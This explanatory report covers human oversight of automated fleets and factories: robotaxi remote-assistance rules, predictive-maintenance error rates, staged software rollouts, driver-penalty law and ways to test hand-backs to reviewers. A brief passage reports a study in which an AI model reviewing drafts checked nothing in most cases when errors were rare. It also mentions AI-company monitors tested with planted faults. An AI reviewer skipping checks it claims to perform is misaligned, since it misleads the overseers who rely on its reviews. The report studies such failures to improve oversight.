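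Baidu returned gradually. Residents saw its cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By early August, people could order rides in three districts, away from the busiest parts of the city. Starting on simpler roads limits the harm if the repair fails, but without a published cause, outsiders can't judge whether it will.

### Rules in California and China

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In the December blackout, calls to Waymo's hotline lasted five minutes on average. The law also covers communication with first responders and geofences around emergency scenes. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company did not commit to this at the March hearing.

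The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests from cars. The closest equivalent for cars is a reporting rule from California's utilities commission, which counts a stop of two minutes or more as a "stoppage event" if the car can't proceed without outside help. The rule creates a record of slow replies but doesn't forbid them, and companies have claimed the data is confidential. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of these stops made public so it can plan for emergencies.

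Where remote operators should be located is also in dispute. Some of Waymo's remote operators work in the Philippines, and a city supervisor asked how they could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. This is plausible because the backlog came from the number of requests, but a distant assistant may know less about local streets. The phone-line rule concerns how quickly a person answers, wherever that person is. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing rules to ensure that remote drivers and assistants meet high standards for "safety, accountability, and responsiveness", according to Awesome Capital's *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025).

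China's new rules put more responsibility on the car. In August 2026, the government released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The draft submitted for approval in June, as 凤凰网 describes it, requires a car to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and doesn't allow it to leave the problem to a remote assistant. This provision sets no time limit for a reply and no location for the assistant, because it covers cases where no assistant is available.

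| Question | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| How fast must someone answer first responders? | Within 30 seconds, since July 2026 | The provision on failed assistance sets no time |
| How fast must someone answer a car? | The utilities commission counts stops of two minutes or more, but this is not a limit | The provision sets no time |
| Where may assistants work? | The phone-line rule doesn't depend on location | The provision doesn't depend on location |
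| What if no assistant is available? | San Francisco is asking for mandatory emergency plans | The car must respond safely by itself, under the June draft |

The two approaches would work well together. Cars that can leave a junction without help reduce emergency calls, and staff on a phone line can deal with the cars that get stuck. San Francisco has asked the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with fleet size and that local agencies help write and rehearse.

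A fast answer also helps little if the person who answers can't move the car. Firefighters in San Francisco first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step delays the emergency response, so a company needs its own recovery crews close enough to arrive before a firefighter has to drive the car.

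## Fleet maintenance, software updates and decisions about drivers

Operators of ordinary fleets use AI to predict repairs, distribute software updates and monitor drivers. People usually have time to make the decisions involved, but only if the system alerts them. Worn brakes on a van, for example, do not attract attention as quickly as a driverless taxi stuck in a junction.

This division of work should suit most fleets.

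| Decision | What the AI may do alone | What needs a person | When the service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Book an inspection or bring one forward | Grounding a vehicle or releasing it for work | Scheduled inspections continue |
| Software updates | Check that a vehicle is ready, and pause a rollout | Starting each stage, and resuming after a pause | Vehicles keep the software they have |
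| Drivers | Warn a driver in the cab, and propose routes | Discipline, suspension and deactivation | Dispatchers assign the work, and missing data counts against nobody |

### Why a silent model does not mean a healthy vehicle

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast failures so that a workshop can repair a vehicle before it breaks down. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) used records from a working fleet of Scania trucks to predict failures of one engine component. In a test on 5,045 trucks, the chosen model wrongly flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy trucks (64%) and missed 14 of the 142 whose component was heading for failure (10%).

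The model gave no warning for 1,770 trucks. One in 126 of these was heading for failure, compared with one in 36 in the whole test fleet, so a truck without a warning is less likely than average to fail. But an operator that inspected only flagged trucks would have called in 65% of the fleet and still left 14 failing trucks on the road.

The false-alarm rate is high because the scoring gives 200 to 500 penalty points for passing a failing truck but only 7 to 10 for flagging a healthy one. The model's errors total 37,733 points, 24% fewer than the 49,671 that would result from treating every truck as about to fail. The paper lists exactly 49,671 for an earlier method, which may have done no better than flagging every truck. Dimidov and colleagues concede that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance back into a kind of preventive maintenance.

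In *Transformer-based Analysis of Vehicle CAN Bus Data for Predictive Maintenance*, Yassine, Zorzan and colleagues report a lower miss rate for a single engine-cooling fault in a large commercial fleet. Their model missed 1.4% of the periods before a fault, but about 65% of its warnings were false. A simpler neural network reduced the share of false warnings to 55% but missed 62% of the periods. Both studies used stored data, so they don't show how mechanics would have responded to the warnings.

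A model can also raise no alarm because it wasn't designed to detect the fault. The absence of an alarm from the cooling model, for example, is no evidence about the brakes. Sensor faults can go undetected too. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a system on data with artificial sensor faults. The system missed 20% of the faulty samples and raised false alarms for 6.8% of the healthy ones.

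Rögnvaldsson et al. found other causes of missing alerts when they followed 19 Swedish city buses for four years. Their method flags any bus that deviates from the rest of the fleet. On one bus, the data logger stopped working after the engine temperature had begun to rise. Another bus had its air compressor replaced twice within six months, yet it was the only one that never showed an air-pressure anomaly. The method also assumes that most of the fleet is healthy, so it could miss a fault that most of the buses share. The same fleet had nine compressor failures on the road. Fan, Nowaczyk and colleagues report in *Predicting Air Compressor Failures with Echo State Networks* that their earlier work detected about half of these failures in time to schedule a workshop visit.

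A maintenance screen should distinguish "no fault found" from "not monitored" and "no recent data". If a van has sent no data for two days, a green light next to its number is misleading.

### Scheduled inspection and the mechanic's decision

Scheduled inspections find faults that the model misses, and they continue when the model is down. They work as a fallback only if the operator hasn't let the model postpone them too far. Suppose a fleet normally inspects its vans every 30,000 km, but the model has extended the interval to 40,000 km for vans that look healthy. If the model goes down, every van that has driven more than 30,000 km since its last inspection is immediately overdue. With 60 such vans and a workshop that can inspect ten a day, clearing the backlog takes six days. Operators should limit extensions so that the workshop could handle the resulting backlog, and should not extend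 the intervals for brakes, steering or legally required inspections.

A live trial can show how accurate the warnings are. The transit authority in New York's Capital Region fitted predictive software to 22 buses. For the first three months, it made no repairs in response to the alerts, to see whether the parts would fail. According to the National Academies' *Use of Automatic Vehicle Monitoring, Vehicle Health Monitoring, and Diagnostic Systems* (2025), over 75% of the predictions were accurate. The report gives no figure for failures that came without a warning. An operator that repeats the trial should also count these failures, and should exclude from the trial any part whose failure could hurt someone.

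Predictions at this authority come two to six days before a failure, which gives a mechanic enough time to look at the bus. Its technicians were sceptical at first and asked why they should replace a part that wasn't bad. Their question is useful because a warning indicates an unusual signal, not necessarily a broken part. The mechanic should be able to ground a vehicle that the model has passed, and to release a flagged vehicle if the mechanic finds no fault. If a serious brake warning arrives at night when no mechanic is on duty, the timeout default should keep the van in the depot until a mechanic has looked at it.

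The model can also help with the release. One of the Swedish buses had abnormal exhaust temperatures for about six months before a workshop repaired its charge air cooler, a plausible cause. The signals stayed abnormal after the repair, and two months later the engine jammed, which took the bus off the road for about 30 days. A mechanic who checked whether the signals had returned to normal would have known the repair hadn't worked.

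### An infotainment update that stopped cars

A software update can give thousands of working vehicles the same fault within hours. On 10 October 2025, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an infotainment update over the mobile network. Cars then suddenly lost power and stranded their drivers, according to WardsAuto.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) attributes the failures to incomplete communication between the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could reset while the car was moving, and the driver got no warning before the car lost power.

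The recall covers 24,238 vehicles. The manufacturer, FCA US, opened a safety investigation on 14 October, and on the same day NHTSA told it of more than 200 complaints. FCA US had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records from 10 October onwards, but knew of no accidents or injuries. It stopped the power losses by changing a policy on its servers while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

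The failure shows why a team can't judge an update only by the system it was meant to change, since a test of the screen and radio would have missed the loss of drive power. It also shows the value of a server-side control, which can protect cars without waiting for each owner to visit a dealer.

### Staged release, halt criteria and rollback

In a staged release, the update goes to a small group of vehicles first and to larger groups only if no serious problem appears. The team should set halt criteria, the conditions that stop the rollout, before the first vehicle installs the update, because people are tempted to explain away bad results once a rollout is under way. This invented plan is for a fleet of 3,000 vans.

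| Stage | Vans | Observation | Halt criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 at one depot | Two days | Any loss of drive power, braking or steering assistance |
| 2 | 300 across all models and regions | Four days | As in stage 1, or more than 1% of installations fail, or more than 2% of vans don't report back |
| 3 | The other 2,670, in daily groups | Until a week after the last group | As in stage 2 |

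A fault that affects one van in 100 has a 26% chance of appearing in the first 30 vans and a 95% chance of appearing in a group of 300. A fault that affects one van in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in the group of 300. The final stage therefore also needs to be split into daily groups, because a halt is useless if every van has already installed the update overnight.

The Jeep fault would probably have appeared in a group of 300 vehicles. The 235 records at FCA US equal about 1% of the recalled vehicles, although some records may describe the same car and not every affected owner will have reported a problem.

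If a van doesn't report back after an update, the update may have disabled the part that sends the reports. When 480 of 500 vans report success, the team should treat the other 20 as possible failures until somebody has contacted their drivers. The rollout should also pause if the monitoring service goes down, because the team can't tell whether updates are failing without it.

Software can pause a rollout by itself because a delay usually does little harm. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, however, the vans waiting for it remain at risk, so an engineer has to quickly compare that risk with the risk of continuing the rollout.

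Rollback means returning a vehicle to its previous software. It is easiest when a control unit has two memory areas. The update goes into one area while the old version stays intact in the other, and the unit switches back if the new version fails to start. Rollback is harder if the update changed several control units that have to match, or converted stored data into a format the old version can't read. The old version may also contain the security hole the update was supposed to close. The team should therefore test the rollback along with the update.

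As a further precaution, engineers can test a new AI model in shadow mode. The model runs on the vehicle without controlling anything, and engineers compare its output with the current model's, as the camera company Netradyne describes in *Engineering Trust in Fleet AI* (2026). This can reveal that the new model makes more mistakes at night, for example, but not a fault that appears only when the new model takes control.

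### When an update may begin

ISO 24089, published in 2023, is the international standard for software update engineering in road vehicles. It covers the organisation, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. UN Regulation 156 is binding in countries that apply it. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States, where the Jeep recall took place, does not apply it. Neither document sets group sizes or numerical criteria for halting a rollout, so the team has to choose its own.

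Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs a process to identify which other systems an update could affect. For updates over a network, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if the installation fails or stops halfway. It must also have enough power to finish the update and carry out that recovery.

Suppose an update takes 40 minutes, restoring the old version takes another 20, and the electronics draw 15 amperes throughout. The installation uses 10 ampere-hours and the recovery 5. A battery with 12 ampere-hours to spare could complete the update, but if the installation failed at the end, the van would have no working version. The update must therefore not begin, even though it would probably succeed.

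A control unit may stop working while it installs new software. If that unit controls braking or steering, the vehicle can't reach a safe state during the installation, so it needs to be in one before the installation starts. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to prevent driving during an update if driving would be unsafe. A fleet operator should add its own conditions, such as where the vehicle is parked, because an update could leave a van immovable in front of a fire station for an hour.

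If the update server fails, vehicles that haven't started installing the update should keep their current software. A vehicle that has started should be able to finish or recover without a connection, so it should download and verify the whole package before installing any of it.

### Alerts that cannot wait and penalties that can

Fleet operators also use AI to monitor drivers. A camera in the cab may detect that a driver is looking at a phone and sound a warning. The software then saves a video clip and lowers the driver's safety score. A low score can lead to worse shifts or a disciplinary meeting. A ride-hailing platform may also deactivate the driver's account, so the driver can no longer work there.

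Netradyne, which sells cameras that give these warnings, argues that a person cannot approve them in real time. Drivers need the warnings in less than a second, a human review takes seconds to minutes, and the connection may fail in a tunnel. The argument is sound, since a van at 90 km/h travels 750 metres during a 30-second review. A false warning also does little harm, although drivers will start to ignore the alerts if there are too many.

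None of this applies to a disciplinary decision, because the video will still be available the next day and a mistake can cost someone their income. Netradyne itself wants people to audit results and handle ambiguous cases.

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for warnings can be far too high for penalties. Suppose a camera wrongly reports phone use once in 200 hours of driving. Someone who drives 40 hours a week would get a false warning every five weeks on average, which is tolerable, and 2.6 in a 13-week quarter. If the company automatically suspended anyone with three reports in a quarter, and the errors occurred at random, it would suspend 48% of the drivers who never touched a phone. In practice the errors may concentrate on certain people, such as a driver who often rests a hand against one ear, and those drivers would be even more likely to be suspended.

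### What the Amsterdam court treated as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the company must still let the person demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021, on an early case against the ride-hailing company Ola).

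Companies can avoid Article 22 if a person really makes the decision, so that person's role matters. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this on 4 April 2023, in cases drivers brought against Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found these reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

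The law firm BDK Advokati concludes from the ruling that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A conversation with the driver also matters. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, Uber could not give examples or numbers of drivers its risk team had spoken to before reaching a final decision.

Three of the four drivers won access to information about the decisions. The fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse. The appeal court also rejected trade secrets as a reason for refusing all explanation. The ruling didn't give anyone their account back, because the case was about access to data. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that a lower Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in a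 separate case.

WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case says the disputed systems also included a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The court treated these as automated decisions too, so a company can't assume that Article 22 applies only when somebody loses their job. If software that assigns routes substantially affects what drivers earn, the company may need to give them an explanation and a way to object.

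A company can check whether its own reviews are more than symbolic by looking at the time spent per case and the reversal rate. A reviewer with seven hours for 120 cases has three and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to watch the video, read the driver's account and look for a technical fault. If tests show that 5% of the camera's reports are false, 500 reviews should lead to about 25 reversals, and a reviewer who has made none is probably just approving the software's recommendations.

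### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted stricter rules for platforms in 2024. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

The directive also requires platforms to have enough reviewers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. These duties are more specific than the oversight duties in the EU AI Act, which do not apply yet.

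The directive covers companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that this includes more businesses than people usually think of as platforms. A haulier with employed drivers on fixed routes may still fall outside the directive, but the GDPR applies either way.

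Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. The European Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which may end in fines.

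A directive generally can't bind a private company until national law implements it, so for now a deactivated driver in Germany has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing employment law. A platform that operates in several countries would probably find it simpler to use the directive's review process everywhere than to maintain a weaker one until each deadline dispute ends.

### When no reviewer is available

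If a proposed penalty times out without review, nothing should happen to the driver until a person has decided. Otherwise, a shortage of reviewers would turn the software's proposals into automatic suspensions, which Article 22 and the directive are meant to prevent.

Some cases are too urgent for that. If a camera repeatedly detects that a driver is falling asleep at three in the morning, the system should tell the driver to stop and should call a manager on duty, who can speak to the driver. As in the factory, the night shift needs someone with the authority to act, in this case by taking the driver off the road. The manager's order to stop driving should be separate from any disciplinary decision, which can wait until the driver has slept and given their side.

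If the camera fails, the driver loses the warnings but can usually keep driving. The company should record the gap as missing data, because a blank hour is not evidence of either a covered lens or careful driving. If the allocation software fails, dispatchers can work from the last approved rota. Drivers who received no offers during the outage should not lose points for accepting too few.

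## Testing the hand-back and monitoring it in service

A hand-back returns a decision from the automated system to people or to a fallback. For example, dispatchers can fall back on the last approved rota, but only if they can find it and still know how to use it. Whoever approves such a design should therefore ask for evidence that the hand-back works. Six tests supply most of that evidence, if the team writes down the expected results beforehand.

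### Six tests

The early tests need little more than a switch, but the later ones take up staff time, so a design that fails an early test should be fixed before anyone schedules a shift of inspectors. The table uses the weld station and the four-person inspection office from the earlier examples.

| Test | What the testers do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdraw the service | Disconnect the weld model, then freeze it while its heartbeat continues | The controller starts the fallback within three seconds of the disconnection and a minute of the freeze; no body passes with an empty result |
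| 2. Delay the service | Hold results back until just before or just after the two-second deadline | The controller uses results that arrive in time, discards late ones, and never attaches a late result to the next weld |
| 3. Insert plausible wrong output | Change the results for known bad welds to "pass" | Other checks catch at least the share that the design assumes, and staff can list every affected body |
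| 4. Flood the reviewers | Raise requests from 60 to 240 an hour | The lines slow after about ten minutes, when the oldest request has waited five; no seat-belt anchor passes unchecked |
| 5. Remove the reviewers | Leave every request unanswered | Each body goes to the side bay after 40 seconds with the record "no decision", and the line stops when the bay is full |
| 6. Restore the service with a backlog | Reconnect the model while the bay is full and old requests are waiting | The model passes a test on known welds, a named person approves the restart, and the backlog shrinks at the planned rate |

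A delay just below the deadline can do more damage than one that exceeds it because it never triggers the fallback. If every result takes 1.9 seconds instead of 0.2, no timer expires but the line may fall behind, so someone should be alerted when results slow down.

For the wrong-output test, testers should remove correct content as well as alter it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. In a hazard analysis, testers could delete a hazard or a driving situation. Litvak tested AI reviewers rather than people and did not measure false alarms. The test should also include sound items, since an inspector who rejects everything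 would catch every planted error.

For driverless fleets, Rudin and colleagues describe finding a control room's limit by raising the number of vehicles per operator in steps until failures appear. A simulator is the right place for this test. They suggest that a company can then set its ratio near that limit, but doing so leaves little room for an event like the San Francisco blackout. They also recommend practising several incidents at once, because the right response to a combination can differ from the response to each incident alone. For example, parking cars at the kerb makes sense in a blackout, but not on a street that fire engines need.

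A fleet operator can test the loss of its reviewers by evacuating the control room without warning the backup site. The cars should stay safe until the backup site takes over. Rudin and colleagues point out that operators trained on one area may struggle with another, so testers should check how good the backup site's advice is as well as how quickly it answers.

Testers often end the restoration test too early, when the service first responds. In Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, the database service that failed first recovered after just under three hours, but customers had problems for almost 12 more, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* explains that a system managing Amazon's rented servers had such a large backlog that it could make no progress until engineers limited new requests. The test should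 therefore run until the backlog is gone and every system that depends on the service is working normally.

### How much a clean result proves

If the fallback starts correctly in all of 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, by the 3/n rule for error-free checks. A fallback with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 trials. With 12 outages a year, a 1% failure rate means about one failed switch every eight years. That rate may be acceptable for cosmetic sealant, but it is far too high for a robot's protective stop.

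One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the cause, the trial count restarts because the design has changed.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 car bodies pass through one simulated outage, the team has tested the switch once. Repeating the same disconnection 300 times on a quiet morning is little better, because it doesn't test the switch on a busy night shift or with a different fault.

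Tests with planted errors give less certainty than people tend to expect. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The share of errors that get through could be from 4% to 21%. If the design assumes a catch rate of at least 85%, this test has not confirmed it. Catching 180 of 200 would just confirm it, because the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

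The same uncertainty affects comparisons over time. A fall from 45 to 41 out of 50 between two quarterly tests could easily be due to chance, so a manager should look for a longer trend before concluding that inspectors have become less careful.

### Why announced drills overstate readiness

When people know a drill is coming, they clear the queue, call in an experienced colleague and watch the screen more closely, so the drill measures the plant at its best. A decision about readiness therefore needs some results from ordinary shifts. Announced drills are still useful for teaching a procedure, and they are the only responsible kind when a surprised person might get hurt.

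Airport security has the best documented example. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has staff pose as passengers and try to smuggle fake weapons and explosives past screeners. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local airport staff did. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, an audit for the US Congress, reports that the TSA partly blamed the difficulty of keeping local tests secret. The TSA then sent teams from headquarters to check the local results. In three consecutive half-year periods, these teams recorded lower detection rates at passenger checkpoints than local testers did, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit.

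The auditors saw how staff found out about the secret tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff recognised the test bag because testers always used the same one.

A car plant can make the same mistakes. If the quality manager walks over whenever a test weld is due, or all the test welds are on the same type of bracket, inspectors will learn to recognise the tests. The TSA's remedies should also work well in a plant: using testers from another site, varying the days and times, and not running a second round once word has spread.

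### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airport X-ray machines also show screeners fictional threats in the images of real bags. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a screener who finds too few of these in a month can be sent for retraining, and one who fails a covert test must stop that duty until retrained. An inspection office could similarly add stored curves from bad welds to the queue. This test uses no physical parts, so no bad part can accidentally reach a customer. If a test uses real parts, staff should count them in and out.

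The office has to measure its own catch rate because it can't rely on one measured elsewhere. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks and proxy measures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted faults to test the automated monitors at two leading AI companies, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

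People miss more defects when defects are rare, so a test that plants 50 bad welds among 100 will overstate the catch rate in service. Planting the same 50 at a rate of one in 100 is closer to real work, but it requires 5,000 reviews, which is about ten eight-hour shifts at 60 an hour.

An AI reviewer can have a similar weakness. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-drafted financial texts for wrong figures after learning how common errors were. When 2% of drafts had errors, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. The experiment covers one model and does not show how people behave. Still, an office testing an AI reviewer should use the error rate and instructions from normal work.

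### MITRE's measures for a control room

Tests cover a few days, while a system may run for years. For driverless fleets, Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures of how well a control room performs in service. Most of the weaknesses in the right-hand column are inferences from the measures' definitions.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle response time | Time from an unplanned stop until the car moves or a crew recovers it | An average can hide a few very long stops |
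| Vehicle recovery events | Trips by a local crew to repair or tow a car | The number also falls if firefighters move the cars instead |
| Emergency responder disruptions | Cases in which responders had to work around a car | Busy responders don't report every case |
| Collisions involving remote assistance | Collisions just after an assistant was involved | A small fleet may have none for years by luck |
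| Forced minimal risk manoeuvres | Orders from the control room to stop safely | A rise can mean worse cars or more alert staff |
| Avoidance area implementation time | Time from a notification until the fleet has the new boundary | The clock ignores a notification that came late |
| Avoidance area violations | Cars that enter a closed area | A car already inside needs separate treatment |
| Repeated incidents | Incidents from a problem that the company had already identified | A narrow definition makes every incident look new |
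| Operations centre downtime | Time without control-room functions | A room that answers very slowly still counts as working |
| Fleet downtime | Time when the fleet is out of service | A sensible suspension looks like poor performance |

These numbers mean little without a base, so Rudin and colleagues divide them by miles driven, fleet size or number of operators. They deliberately leave out the number of requests for remote assistance. One company may let its cars cross a double yellow line to pass a parked van, while another requires identical cars to request assistance first. The second fleet will send more requests but may well be safer.

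### Measures for the office and the plant

Three of these measures adapt easily to engineering and production. The override rate is an addition.

| Measure | Engineering office | Factory | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | From the discovery of a wrong rating to its correction in every document that uses it | From the first wrong result to the last suspect body on hold | The clock may stop when somebody opens the alert |
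| Repeated incidents | A kind of hazard that the AI has missed before | A defect with a known cause | Staff may define "the same cause" too narrowly |
| Time without cover | Neither the tool nor a qualified engineer is available | Neither the model nor its fallback works | A service that gives wrong answers counts as available |
| Override rate | Share of AI ratings that engineers change | Share of AI results that inspectors reverse | A low rate can mean a good model or inattentive reviewers |

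*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* splits response time into the delays before the alert, before a person reviews it, and before the problem is under control. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the faulty run continued for another two and a half hours. Response time measured only to the start of the review would have been a misleadingly good 18 minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on automated software security, recommends timing the halt itself in drills.

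Planted errors help interpret the override rate. Suppose inspectors at two plants each reverse 0.5% of the model's results. At one plant they catch 47 of 50 planted errors, so the model probably makes few errors. At the other they catch 20, so they are probably missing many real errors too.

The inspectors at the second plant may lack something they need to do the job, rather than being careless. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgement in practice. It advises checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. A manager should do this before sending anyone for retraining.

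### Widening slowly and narrowing at once

If the AI gets good results, a team may consider letting it do more by itself. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes rules for this in teams that share work with AI. Each type of task has one of four levels of autonomy, and it moves up only after a minimum number of work cycles, such as two-week planning periods.

| Level | What the AI does | How people check it | Cycles before the next level |
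|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person who does the work | As part of their own work | 3 |
| 2 | Produces the output | They review all of it before delivery | 5 |
| 3 | Produces the output | They check a sample afterwards, 20% at first | 8 |
| 4 | Works independently within limits | They monitor the limits and audit periodically | None |

A task moves up only if its error rate has stayed below a threshold, no critical error has occurred, and the team has the capacity for the checks at the new level. With two-week cycles, moving from level 1 to level 4 takes at least 32 weeks. Bara's rules limit a task to level 2 if an error could have serious consequences for safety, however good the task's record. A weld model could therefore reach level 3 for brackets but not for seat-belt anchors.

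Moving down is much quicker. One critical error or two consecutive cycles above the error threshold is enough. Any team member can order the move without approval. Moving down should be easier than moving up because production pressure steadily favours more autonomy, and an unnecessary week of extra checks usually does less harm than a week of unsafe output.

The numbers have little evidence behind them. Bara calls them reasoned estimates that need calibration and leaves field studies to future work. The worked example is an invented software team. Counting cycles is a weak test because a model that makes a critical error in one cycle out of 20 still has an 86% chance of getting through three cycles without one, and a 66% chance of getting through eight. Counting checked outputs is more informative. To show that critical errors affect fewer than 1% of outputs, a team needs about 300 checked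 outputs with no critical errors, which takes 15 cycles at 20 outputs per cycle.

Bara's rules also create a staffing problem. When a team discovers a serious error, it moves from level 3 to level 2 and must review everything instead of a 20% sample, so its workload rises fivefold that day. Bara also requires a move down when the team lacks the capacity to check, which worsens the shortage unless the team takes on less work. A plant should therefore include a sudden move down in its flood test and decide beforehand how far the line will slow.

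Keeping autonomy narrow for too long also has a drawback. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people who approve many actions one by one will catch fewer errors than people who audit a sample of actions within firm limits. Research on automation bias makes this plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A plant with both approval and audit stations could test it by seeding the same errors at each and comparing how many are caught.

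### What an investigator needs

After a bad weld reaches a customer, an investigator has to reconstruct what the model, the controller and the inspector each did. A log that contains only the final "pass" is almost useless for this.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the model receive and answer? | The resistance curve, the result and the score |
| Which rules were in force? | Model version, threshold and mode, and who approved them |
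| Why did the case go to a person, or not? | The trigger, or a note that none applied |
| Where did the time go? | Times of the result, the alert, the start of the review, the decision and the physical action |
| What did the inspector have to work with? | The information on the screen and the length of the queue |
| Who decided? | The person, the choice and a short reason, or "timeout default" |
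| What happened afterwards? | The body number, later tests and repairs |

All the machines' clocks have to agree, or the investigator can't tell whether the inspector answered before or after the body moved on. The station should also store its log locally, since the outage under investigation may have cut off the central server.

For AI-generated engineering work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, how severe they were, and when somebody found them. The time of discovery is especially useful. If reviewers used to find most defects and testers now find them on the track, reviews have probably become weaker, even if the total number of defects hasn't changed.

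The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a weld, which may fail after ten years. Storage is rarely a good reason to delete logs sooner, since 1.5 million welds a shift at two kilobytes each take up three gigabytes. Somebody should also regularly try to reconstruct a few old cases to find missing fields while they are still easy to fix, because they can't be fixed after an accident.

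### When to test again

Test results apply only to the combination of model, people and process that was tested. Rudin and colleagues warn that retraining can produce entirely new behaviour, so data from before and after a new release should stay separate. If the old model had 200 error-free trials and the new one has had 100, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 3%, not the 1% obtained by pooling all 300 trials.

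| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, supplier, training data or threshold | Wrong output, planted errors and flood |
| Fewer reviewers, a new shift pattern or a new team | Flood, removal of reviewers and planted errors |
| New material, faster line or new type of joint | Delay, wrong output and flood |
| New server, network or backup | Withdrawal, delay and restoration |
| Serious error in service | The test that should have revealed it, after improving that test |

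A new model needs a flood test even if it is as accurate as the old model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If a similar change raised the inspection office's load by a third, from 60 to about 80 requests an hour, the average wait with four inspectors would more than triple, from 10 seconds to about 33 seconds.

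Some changes happen without a decision by the plant. A cloud provider may update a model, experienced inspectors may leave one at a time, and people forget procedures they never use. The regular checks with known cases can reveal that a model has changed. The plant also needs to test the people and the fallback on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, even if nothing seems to have changed.
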